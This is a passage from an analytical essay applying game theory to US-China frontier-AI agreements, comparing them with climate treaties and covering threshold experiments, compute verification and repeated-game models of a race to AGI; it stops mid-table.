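DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, checked how many games could describe climate talks between two great powers or blocs. If each side has two moves, there are four outcomes, which each side can rank in 24 ways, making 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either side's moves does not create a new game, so 144 remain. DeCanio and Fremstad judged 25 of them potentially relevant to climate. These included the prisoner's dilemma, coordination games, chicken, games without conflict, and cycles, in which one side always wants to change its move.

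Two countries can cycle between racing and restraint if one has the preferences of a chicken player and the other those of a stag hunter. When both restrain, the chicken player starts racing. The stag hunter then races too, the chicken player backs down to end the joint race, the stag hunter stops too, and the sequence starts again. Models of AI development that give both countries the same payoffs exclude this cycle by assumption.

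A reply in the same journal, *Modeling international climate change negotiations more responsibly*, asked whether such simplified games can provide reliable policy advice. These games are more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting what a government will do. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* uses them this way for AI, where the game depends on how each side sees the benefits and harms of AI, its own capacity, and the distribution of the gains.

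In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) questioned all models based on free-riding (leaving the cost to others). Drawing on quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, they argued that the evidence for free-riding is weak given the theory's influence. They see climate politics mainly as a conflict over who gains and who loses, such as that between coal mine owners and the firms that would replace them.

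According to a 2023 comment by Kennard and Schnakenberg, Aklin and Mildenberger take free-riding theory to imply that countries respond to one another's policies in kind and do nothing without a formal agreement. Barrett's model has neither implication. In it, each country abates one unit without a treaty, and countries outside a treaty still abate one unit when others sign. Free-riding means that countries do less than would be best for all of them, so climate policies that a country adopts alone are weak evidence against it.

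Distribution could still matter a great deal for AI. Donald Trump has claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). One possible reason for such a claim is fear that China would exploit American restraint. But a government could also make it mainly to protect the profits of its own AI companies, and then proof that China was limiting its own AI development would do little to change that government's policy.

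### A danger line that nobody can locate

In the commons example, each bit of pollution does the same harm. If disaster strikes only when total pollution crosses a threshold, the country that would push the total past it has a strong reason of its own to stop. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether this incentive is enough to produce cooperation.

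Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to the group, paying €0.10 each for the first ten and €1 each for the rest. Every chip given earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group gave too few chips, each member lost a large sum. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg did not mention climate change to the students.

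In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. If everyone gives 15 chips, each student pays €6 and earns €7.50. A student who gives nothing while the rest give 15 gains €5.25 but triggers the €15 loss. No student can reach the threshold alone, so giving chips is a waste if nobody else does. Reaching the threshold and everyone giving nothing are therefore both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

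In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 and was set by spinning a wheel after the students had chosen. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Adding the usual earnings brings the gain to €0.20 each, or €2 for all ten students, while an expensive chip costs €1. The group should therefore buy chips all the way to 200, but no student has a selfish reason to buy the expensive ones, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

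| Version | Groups that avoided disaster | Average pledge per student | Average contribution per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| Loss uncertain (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Threshold uncertain (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

When the threshold was known, 98% of the students gave at least what they had pledged. Two students who gave far less caused the only two failures. When the threshold was unknown, at least three-quarters gave less than they had pledged, although their average pledge was slightly higher. The students told Barrett and Dannenberg that trust mattered more when the threshold was known. They also trusted one another more in those games, because each could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word.

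Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but this result does not carry over easily to AI. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, exceeded the €5.25 that a student could gain by giving nothing, so students faced the same kind of game whatever the size of the loss. Estimates of the danger from AI vary so widely that one government could be in a stag hunt and another in a prisoner's dilemma.

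In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how precisely a group needs to know the threshold. With these payoffs, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. Behaviour changed sharply near that width. No group avoided disaster when the range was 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but 40% did when it was 145 to 155.

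In practice, countries might learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40, which they could contribute toward a threshold over ten rounds. Members of a group that fell short lost 90% of their remaining money. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of the groups contributed enough to reach it, but only 30% contributed that much when it could be anything from $0 to $240.

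Some groups got a warning halfway through. When it narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, 40% of groups reached $120, compared with 70% when it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. With ten groups in each condition, the 70% rate was not a statistically significant improvement over no warning. Only 20% of the groups with the narrower range reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe.

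Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, or whether one such level exists. To see how this affects two countries, suppose that each further step in capability is worth 8 to the country that takes it, that each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next several steps.

| Steps at which the danger may begin | Expected harm of one step to each country | Expected harm to both together | What a country does | Best for both |
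|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one (known) | 100 | 200 | Stops | Stop |
| Any of the next 10 | 10 | 20 | Stops | Stop |
| Any of the next 20 | 5 | 10 | Goes on | Stop |
| Any of the next 50 | 2 | 4 | Goes on | Go on |

Moderate uncertainty produces a prisoner's dilemma. With greater uncertainty, neither country wants to stop, because the harm expected from any one step is small. But if the gain of 8 from a step comes entirely at the rival's expense, the two countries gain nothing jointly and would do better to stop in every row. The dilemma then persists however wide the uncertainty is. Safety research could also move the point at which the danger begins.

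*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. The experiments suggest that the brakes would matter more than the warning signs. A warning helped only if it located the danger very precisely, and AI developers have no agreed scale for locating it. Governments could set a threshold themselves, for example by limiting the computing power used to train a system. But crossing a negotiated threshold does not cause a disaster, so the threshold deters nobody unless it carries a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a political one would not be credible.

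### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a treaty can penalize countries that stay out, without a world government. It limited chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and restricted trade with countries that did not take part. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, a country that loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free-riding will want to join as long as it is sure that others will.

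In the two-country commons example, suppose a country that cuts its pollution also restricts trade with one that does not, which lowers the polluter's payoff by 1.5. T then falls from 2 to 0.5, below the R of 1, and the game becomes a stag hunt. P stays at 0 because neither country restricts trade if neither cuts its pollution. The required confidence is 67%, so the treaty still has to give each country reason to expect that the other will take part.

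Substitutes for the chemicals also helped, because they meant a country gave up less by phasing the chemicals out. If the cost of a cut in the example falls from 3 to 2.5, a penalty of just over 0.5 is enough to produce a stag hunt, whereas before the penalty had to be more than 1. If the cost falls to 1.5, restraint becomes the dominant strategy and the treaty needs no penalty. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be systems that provide most of the economic benefits without the most dangerous capabilities. They would appeal most to a country that cares more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence first.

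The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but it had no penalty for staying out, and the United States never ratified it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thought the limits too loose, but argued that tighter ones would not help unless a treaty enforced both participation and compliance. He doubted that severe trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate for climate change, and recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. A similar approach to AI would separate agreements on incident notices and common tests from limits on frontier training, so that disagreement over the limits would not delay the rest.

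Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. Hurlstone and colleagues note that the pledges fall short of the agreement's goals, much as pledges in the experiments fell short of the groups' proposals. Almost every country joined, and Barrett's model predicts that a treaty with so many members will require little of them. But uncertainty about the threshold or opposition from domestic industries could also have caused the weak pledges, so the history of climate talks does not show which explanation is right.

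The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to bring penalties back. In his 2015 paper, members of a "climate club" would adopt a common target price for carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He found that without a penalty, no stable club would achieve much more than countries do separately, whereas even a fairly small tariff could hold together a large club with a moderate carbon price. A tariff on all imports can hurt even an outsider that sells few polluting goods, but members must trade enough with that outsider for the tariff to matter.

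Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of development that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. This threat differs from Montreal's restrictions because Washington would carry it out while also racing. It would lower China's payoff from a joint race (P), which could make a deal more attractive than no deal. It would deter China from cheating on the deal only if the same penalty followed a breach, lowering the payoff from cheating (T).

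The penalty for staying out of an agreement can be the loss of a benefit rather than a punishment. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, the treaty that limited oil discharges from tankers through technical standards. Such a standard becomes more valuable to each country as others adopt it, so a country that refuses loses the benefit of compatibility. A common safety certificate for AI systems could work the same way if customers in both markets required it. It would probably do less to stop a secret military project, because such a project doesn't depend on customers.

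### What passed into the AI models

The idea most clearly borrowed from environmental economics is that racing harms both countries, no matter who races. The one-shot RAND model includes this harm, but the first racer causes all of it, whereas in the commons example every polluter adds the same amount. This difference allows the RAND model, unlike the simple commons problem, to be a stag hunt. Gan's model of three AI companies is closer to the commons because each company's speed adds to the total danger.

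The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) describes overfishing and climate change as prisoner's dilemmas that turn into stag hunts over time, because the damage builds up, becomes visible and reduces the reward for defecting. It argues that AGI will probably remain a prisoner's dilemma, because the winner may keep the gains and a rival's progress is hard to see. In its account, the game would move towards a stag hunt only if both countries came to believe that whoever races to build AGI is likely to lose control of their own system.

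The post is too optimistic about climate change. Visible damage does not make restraint the better choice for a country if each further unit of pollution still harms it less than cutting that unit would cost. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that the prospect of catastrophe changes the game only when countries know quite precisely where the threshold is. In this respect, climate change may be more like AI than the post assumes.

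Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Unless it is conditional on trust or penalties, this conclusion holds only in a harmony game.

Many other writers on AI have drawn on nuclear arms control, including Goldstein and Salib for their transparency measures and Stafford and Trager for their proposed bargain. The blog post also treats nuclear weapons as a closer match than climate change, but argues that AGI lacks much of what kept the nuclear rivalry stable. Like Hunter Ash, it argues that the loser would have no way to retaliate. It adds that the race may leave only years for diplomacy and that data centres give off less obvious signals than a nuclear test.

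David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, drew the same contrast with the Cold War. According to the Associated Press, he told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right, the environmental remedies would be hard to use too, because a country can restrict trade in response to a breach only if it detects the breach.

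## How developing software differs from emitting carbon

Treaties on carbon dioxide and on frontier AI would both require countries to give up something profitable because it endangers everyone. But a frontier model is worth more to its owner than a tonne of carbon dioxide, it may cause harm in a single accident, other people can copy it, and its development is harder to observe than emissions. Some of these differences make an AI agreement harder to keep than a climate treaty, while others make it easier.

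### A by-product and a prize

Governments want electricity, steel and transport, and would gladly have them without the carbon emissions. A frontier model, by contrast, is itself what the developer wants, and part of its value comes from having it before the rival does.

In the two-country commons example, R = 1, T = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Suppose a country that goes ahead alone also takes 2 from the other, as the first owner of a powerful model might take markets or military advantage. T rises to 4 and S falls to −3, while R and P stay the same. Going ahead alone is now better than joint restraint by 3 instead of 1, so the trade penalty of 1.5 that turned the carbon game into a stag hunt is too small. A penalty of 3.5 would be enough, but each country would need to be 86% confident that the other will show restraint, compared with 67% in the carbon game, because it has much more to lose by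 showing restraint alone.

Emitting carbon also involves some rivalry, since a country with lax rules may attract factories from stricter ones. But a lead in AI might compound, because the owner of a model can use it to get further ahead. *Why AGI is not like climate change* adds that a promised prize can drive a race even if it isn't real, as long as decision-makers believe in it. Such beliefs are less likely with carbon, because coal has a market price and nobody expects burning it to end strategic competition permanently.

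### Total emissions and single accidents

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it. If half the world's emitters make cuts, they reduce the harm even if the others don't. But a single careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe even if all the others are careful.

This difference pushes the game towards a stag hunt only under certain conditions. Suppose that each country's project has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other's, and that each country loses D if a catastrophe happens. The probability of catastrophe is then q with one project and 2q − q² with two. Suppose also that a country racing alone gains g and its rival loses g. A country prefers joint restraint to racing alone if g is less than qD, but it joins a race that its rival has started if g is more than q(1 − q)D. The game is therefore a stag hunt when g is between q(1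 − q)D and qD. The table gives the ranges for D = 100.

| Danger from one project | Danger from two | Restraint is dominant if g is | Stag hunt if g is | Prisoner's dilemma if g is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | Below 9 | 9 to 10 | Above 10 |
| 50% | 75% | Below 25 | 25 to 50 | Above 50 |
| 90% | 99% | Below 9 | 9 to 90 | Above 90 |

If each project carries a 10% risk, the second adds nearly as much danger as the first, just as a second polluter adds to the first one's emissions, and the stag hunt almost disappears. The stag-hunt argument therefore holds only if each project is very dangerous or there is another reason why the second adds little. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome, so a second project would add little danger.

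If only the first superintelligence matters, developers outside an agreement are more of a problem than outsiders to a climate treaty. Suppose ten developers could each build a superintelligence with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each project is an independent danger, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65%, and persuading nine developers to stop reduces it to 10%. If only the first system matters, the risk is 10% whether there are ten developers or one. The nine that stopped would have given up their chance at the prize, and the risk would fall only if the last developer used the extra time to make its system safer.

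### A lead that can leak

Climate policy in one country often spreads remedies, such as cheaper solar panels, to other countries. AI development spreads the capability itself, along with its dangers. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. A rival may steal the file or use a method called distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers. A developer may also publish the weights for anyone to use. The Associated Press reports that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, while China promotes its own cheaper, open models around the world.

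Copying shortens a lead, which lowers T and raises S. Suppose each month of a lead adds 1 to the leader's payoff and subtracts 1 from the other country's, and that if either country races, each faces an expected loss of 10.

| How long the lead lasts | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | 14 | −10 | −34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 months | 0 | −4 | −10 | −16 | Stag hunt |

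With the shorter lead, the required confidence is 60%. The blog post similarly lists theft and open release among the things that could change the game, because a winner is unlikely to remain one. So although better protection against theft would keep others from getting dangerous models, it would also make winning the race more tempting.

Copying also makes restraint less durable. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* (2026) that without intervention, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose today's frontier risks. Two countries that stopped at the frontier might still face part of the danger they had stopped to avoid some years later. This lowers R, especially if existing models are already close to being dangerous. Copying would weaken an agreement less if the countries made it before dangerous models existed.

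### When the same capability needs fewer chips

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing power. Inspectors enforcing a treaty can count chips but not algorithmic improvements. A limit on computing power therefore prevents less of the danger each year unless it is lowered.

The size of this effect depends on how fast the number of chips required falls. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint, 2026), by a group of researchers who favour a pause, says that training a model well beyond OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The table starts with 300,000 chips and applies two assumed rates of improvement.

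| Years after the agreement | Chips needed if the requirement halves each year | Chips needed if it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 75,000 | 33,000 |
| 4 | 19,000 | 3,700 |
| 6 | 4,700 | 410 |

A pause would probably slow the decline, since researchers test new methods by training models. The group says a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Under the table's faster assumption, inspectors would be looking for a few hundred chips by the sixth year.

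Countries tighten carbon targets because they want fewer emissions, but they have to tighten a limit on compute just to keep it as strict as it was. If they leave the limit unchanged, R falls because they give up the same amount for less protection. Tightening it also lowers R, because the agreement then covers more and more ordinary commercial computing.

### A trace in the hardware

Governments can estimate carbon emissions from fuel records because every tonne of carbon that burns completely produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and satellites provide a check. The newsletter Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* (2026) objects that frontier AI "does not exactly emit gasses" for satellites to detect, and concludes that a pacing agreement with China would be unverifiable by nature. It treats the Paris Agreement as a warning, because the United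 States pledged prompt cuts while China pledged only that its emissions would peak around 2030. But those terms were public, so this is an objection to the agreement's terms rather than a problem that satellite monitoring could have solved.

Dossier is right that code leaves little trace. People can copy a model, improve an algorithm or run a finished system without any large new installation. Training a frontier model, however, takes chips, buildings and electric power on a very large scale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, contrasts this with cyber weapons, which a country can build on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. When the study was written, even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train.

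The chips are easiest to track before they are sold. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Mint article. Millions of chips have already been sold, and according to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking them is considerably harder than tracking new production.

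Even a complete inventory of chips would reveal less about AI development than fuel records reveal about carbon emissions. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but the same hardware can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or do something unrelated to AI. Harack and colleagues conclude that one country cannot verify another's compliance with rules about computations without that country's cooperation.

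An inventory of chips limits how much training a country can hide. Suppose a country has a million chips, and inspectors can account for everything that 950,000 of them did. If a forbidden training run needs 300,000 chips for six months, the remaining 50,000 would take three years to complete it. This limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation required drops to a third each year, then two years later the same 50,000 chips would need only four months. Inspectors would have to account for almost all of the hardware to give the same assurance.

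Compute is also a worse measure of harm than tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations without showing that the resulting model was safe. Governments still have to choose a rule that addresses the danger.

### What inspectors could check

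Harack and colleagues judged how well countries could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
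| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The data-centre row matters most for the US-China game because it covers limits on frontier training. Harack and colleagues propose a method that lets a country prove what it ran without handing over its models. While the data centre runs, equipment there turns the code, data and model into a short string called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the files, but only the same files will reproduce it. The country later loads the files into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and jointly guard. If the files reproduce the string, the neutral centre runs tests on them and reports only whether they pass. Inspectors check at the outset that the hardware is what the country says it is, and continuous monitoring then shows whether anybody alters it.

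Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these commitments, which might allow an early start on part of the world's hardware. Countries could also fit new devices to the network equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues think countries could design and install these devices within months with a concentrated effort, although nobody yet knows the cost at large scale. New features inside the chips would take years, and neither side could fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

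Baker and colleagues break the task into four checks. Two concern the computing a country declares, and test whether its models and their outputs were produced as it says and whether they have the required properties. The other two concern unexplained work in known data centres and the existence of undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence, ranging from chip features and power meters to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Countries will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research on them advances considerably. The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it had not been formally peer reviewed.

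Countries can start with simpler checks. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists what countries can verify now or soon, including the amount of compute, where it is and how it is divided between training and running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly separates the goals of verifying where chips are, confirming that no large training run took place on known chips and confirming that safety tests are authentic.

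Some commitments the two countries might make are therefore much easier to verify than others. Inspectors could check a ban on superintelligence by looking for large training runs, as long as building a superintelligence still requires one. A commitment to slow down is harder to verify if some progress comes from better algorithms. The neutral data centre is well suited to shared safety tests. A country can show that it sent an incident notice, but it can hardly prove that it had nothing else to report.

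Inspections that show compliance may also expose secrets. Fuel records reveal something about an economy, but AI inspectors would work close to commercial models and perhaps military ones. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, joint restraint is worth 6 to each country and a joint race is worth 3. If inspection exposed secrets worth more than 3 to each country, both would prefer the race, as in deadlock. The neutral data centre is meant to reduce this loss. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors visiting one do not learn about the other.

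### Whether Sacks is right

David Sacks objects that the United States cannot verify any Chinese commitment on AI, whereas it could verify Soviet commitments. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) hold in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow it to be "verified, reported, and independently audited".

Sacks's claim, applied to limits on frontier training, is close to what Harack and colleagues found in 2025. A president who signed such a limit without first building the means to check it would largely be relying on trust. But Sacks was speaking of any commitment, and countries can already verify a pooled project or the location of declared chips. The present lack of tools for checking training limits also does not show that they are impossible to build. Martin and Kelly's view is more plausible as a goal for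 the next few years than as a description of what inspectors can do now. Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable unless governments pay for the equipment.

The Cold War supports Sacks's argument less than he suggests. The superpowers verified their nuclear agreements from a distance until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles, and under it each side's inspectors visited the other's sites. Other cases are less encouraging, since governments took decades to agree on how to verify limits on chemical weapons, and the treaty on biological weapons still has no verification protocol.

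An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, attributes part of the difficulty with biology to the technology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines one may also see trade secrets. The article draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. It places frontier compute between the easier and harder cases, because an inspector can find a cluster of thousands of advanced chips, but the cluster may be doing ordinary work. Harack and colleagues reply that earlier pessimism about AI, including Vaynman and Volpe's, did not consider methods that check a computation without exposing it.

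Verification also doesn't have to be perfect. Wagman accepts that it can't be, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. If a country gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 if caught, a 25% chance of detection cancels the expected gain, provided that detection comes in time for the penalty to matter. Wagman also wants both sides to treat an unusual increase in a country's computing power as a warning sign, which requires only the kind of evidence that hardware already provides.

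### Few suppliers and few developers

Defenders of the environmental comparison can reply that AI should be easier to govern than carbon. Every country burns fuel, while only a few companies can train frontier models and even fewer can supply the hardware. A climate treaty needs wide membership to achieve much, but an AI agreement could start with the US, China and the countries that host the main chip suppliers.

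In October 2026 the group behind the Mint article, more than two dozen researchers, published a plan for what they call a hardwired pause, which relies on this concentration. Two of them explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training requires. Governments would phase out the old chips, including those in centres like the Stargate site in Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. The pause would last about ten years.

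Such chips would reduce what a country gives up by restraining itself, as substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons did under the Montreal Protocol. In the earlier example of a complete stop with a shared cost of 3, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 7, P = 3 and S = −1. If continued use of existing models is worth an extra 2 to a country that restrains, whatever its rival does, R rises to 8 and S to 1. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which a country does better to restrain if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will too. A halt in the production of training chips would also lower T, since a country that broke the agreement would have to rely on an old and shrinking stock.

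The reply is a good one, but a concentrated supply chain does more to help enforce restraint than to make governments want it. A government that values superintelligence above joint restraint will still want it, however few factories make the chips. Control would also be uneven, because TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are all based in places friendly to the United States. China might therefore see supervision of the supply chain as another form of export control. China has some leverage of its own because its plants produce most of the world's refined rare earths, which the Mint article includes among the bottlenecks.

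The concentration may not last either. *The Closing Window* considers the speculative possibility of making AI chips without today's enormous factories. It expects that governments that lose the ability to track new chips will find it difficult to regain, and that the release of autonomous AI models will be almost impossible to undo. Countries can negotiate over carbon for decades and still check emissions with much the same fuel records, but an AI agreement could become harder to check while they negotiate.

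The table sets out the direction in which each difference moves the game, compared with the simple carbon game.

| Difference | Carbon | Frontier AI | Effect on the payoffs | Moves the game towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a country gets from going ahead | Energy and goods, with emissions as a by-product | The model itself, worth more to the first owner | T rises, S falls | Prisoner's dilemma |
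| How harm arises | From total emissions | Possibly from one project | T falls; a second racer may lower P only a little | Stag hunt, if one project carries most of the danger |
| Whether a lead lasts | Little to copy | Rivals can copy, steal or distil a model | T falls, S rises | Stag hunt |
| What spreads despite restraint | Cleaner technology, as well as emissions | Existing models, including dangerous ones | R falls | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
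| What happens to a fixed limit | It stays equally strict | It weakens as algorithms improve | R falls | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| What an observer can measure | Fuel, which determines emissions | Hardware, which only limits what a country could have trained | T stays high while cheating goes undetected | Prisoner's dilemma, until verification works |
| What inspection exposes | Mostly economic data | Commercial and perhaps military secrets | R falls | Deadlock, if the loss is large |
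| Who must take part | Nearly every country | A few developers and chip suppliers | T falls if suppliers enforce the agreement | Stag hunt |
| Substitutes for the dangerous activity | Clean energy | Existing models on inference-only chips | R and S rise | Stag hunt or harmony |

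## Repeated play, detection and the threat of sabotage

Most of the models so far let each country choose once. In practice, the United States and China can each change pace after seeing what the other has done. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as a country that cheats loses more later than it gains now. AI weakens the incentive to show restraint because the country that wins the race may never have to face the consequences of cheating.

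### The threat of a future race

Suppose two countries repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. Both use a strategy called a grim trigger, in which each holds back until either one races, and then both race forever. The first country to race gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the country can expect nine more rounds on average, so it gives up 9 to gain 1. Racing first is worthwhile only when the chance of another round is below 50%.

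The threat of punishment fails if both countries know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other for cheating in that round, so both race. Cheating in the round before then goes unpunished too, because both will race in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If the game has no known end, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation, a result called the folk theorem.

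### A game that ends when AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues argue that the standard repeated game misses a critical feature of AGI, that it arrives once and ends the game. Their many-round model repeats the choice from their one-shot model, with the same prizes for arriving first (A) and second (B), chance x that a country restraining alone still gets there first, and shared cost of racing (c). Here q is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round (RAND writes p). In that case, each country collects an interim return from ordinary AI progress and they play again. The interim return is C if both restrain, D if both race, and F for a country that races alone.

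If any cheating leads to a permanent race, restraint holds when

c + (q/(1 − q))(C − D) > (1 − q)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + q(F − D).

The right-hand side is what a country gains by racing for one round before its rival responds. In that round, the country has a better chance of being first if AGI arrives and a higher interim return if it doesn't. The left-hand side is what the country loses by starting the race. Both countries bear a loss when AGI arrives, and the country's interim return is lower in every round until then.

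With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If C = 2, D = 1 and F = 3, the right-hand side is 2 for any q and the left-hand side is 1 + q/(1 − q), so restraint holds only if q is above 50%.

Abraham and colleagues point out that countries can punish cheating only if they can detect it. In their formula, the rival can respond after one round. The last column of the table extends the example to slower detection.

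| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Average rounds until AGI | Value of joint restraint | Value of racing alone for one round, then a joint race | Rounds of undetected racing that restraint can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 (a tie) |
| 25% | 1.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | None |

As AGI gets closer, restraint becomes harder to sustain and countries have to detect cheating faster, because a country that cheats is more likely to win before anyone responds and fewer rounds remain to punish it.

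RAND holds q constant and lists this as a limitation. If both countries instead knew that q would drop from 90% to 25% on a certain date, they would expect restraint to collapse then. Neither would lose anything by cheating just before that date, so the agreement would unravel backward from it, as in a game with a known last round. Real governments do not know the date, which makes this unraveling less likely. But if both came to believe the same confident forecast of when AGI will arrive, they might start racing long before it arrived.

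In the model, AGI is also equally likely to arrive whether the countries race or restrain, so restraint makes AGI safer without delaying it. A pause that delayed AGI would probably be easier to sustain, since each country would receive the higher return for more rounds.

A more doubtful assumption is that, until AGI arrives, joint restraint yields a higher payoff than a joint race (C above D). This could be true if racing mostly wastes money. But faster development also brings better products sooner, which would raise D. If D were 2 instead of 1, the threat of a permanent race would be too weak to sustain restraint at any value of q. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate these interim payoffs.

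A threat to race forever after one breach is hard to believe because, as Barrett argues of such threats, everyone would gain by starting again. At a q of 90%, a permanent race is worth 14 to each country and a return to restraint is worth 24. A shorter punishment is more believable, and in this example two rounds of joint racing followed by a return to restraint are enough to deter one round of cheating. A single round of racing falls just short. A short punishment also does less damage if the accusation is false.

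### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. If either company exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume the companies care only about profit, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

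In this model, a company shows restraint by keeping pace with the safe level. The table shows the value of restraint when full speed is 1, g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and the discount rate is 3, values that appear in the paper's examples. Beyond the safe level, disaster occurs at a constant rate. The four payoffs apply if each company must choose one speed and keep it forever. The last column gives the paper's result when the companies can respond to each other.

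| Danger | R | T | P | S | Game if each chooses once | Equilibria if each can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Deadlock | Both race |
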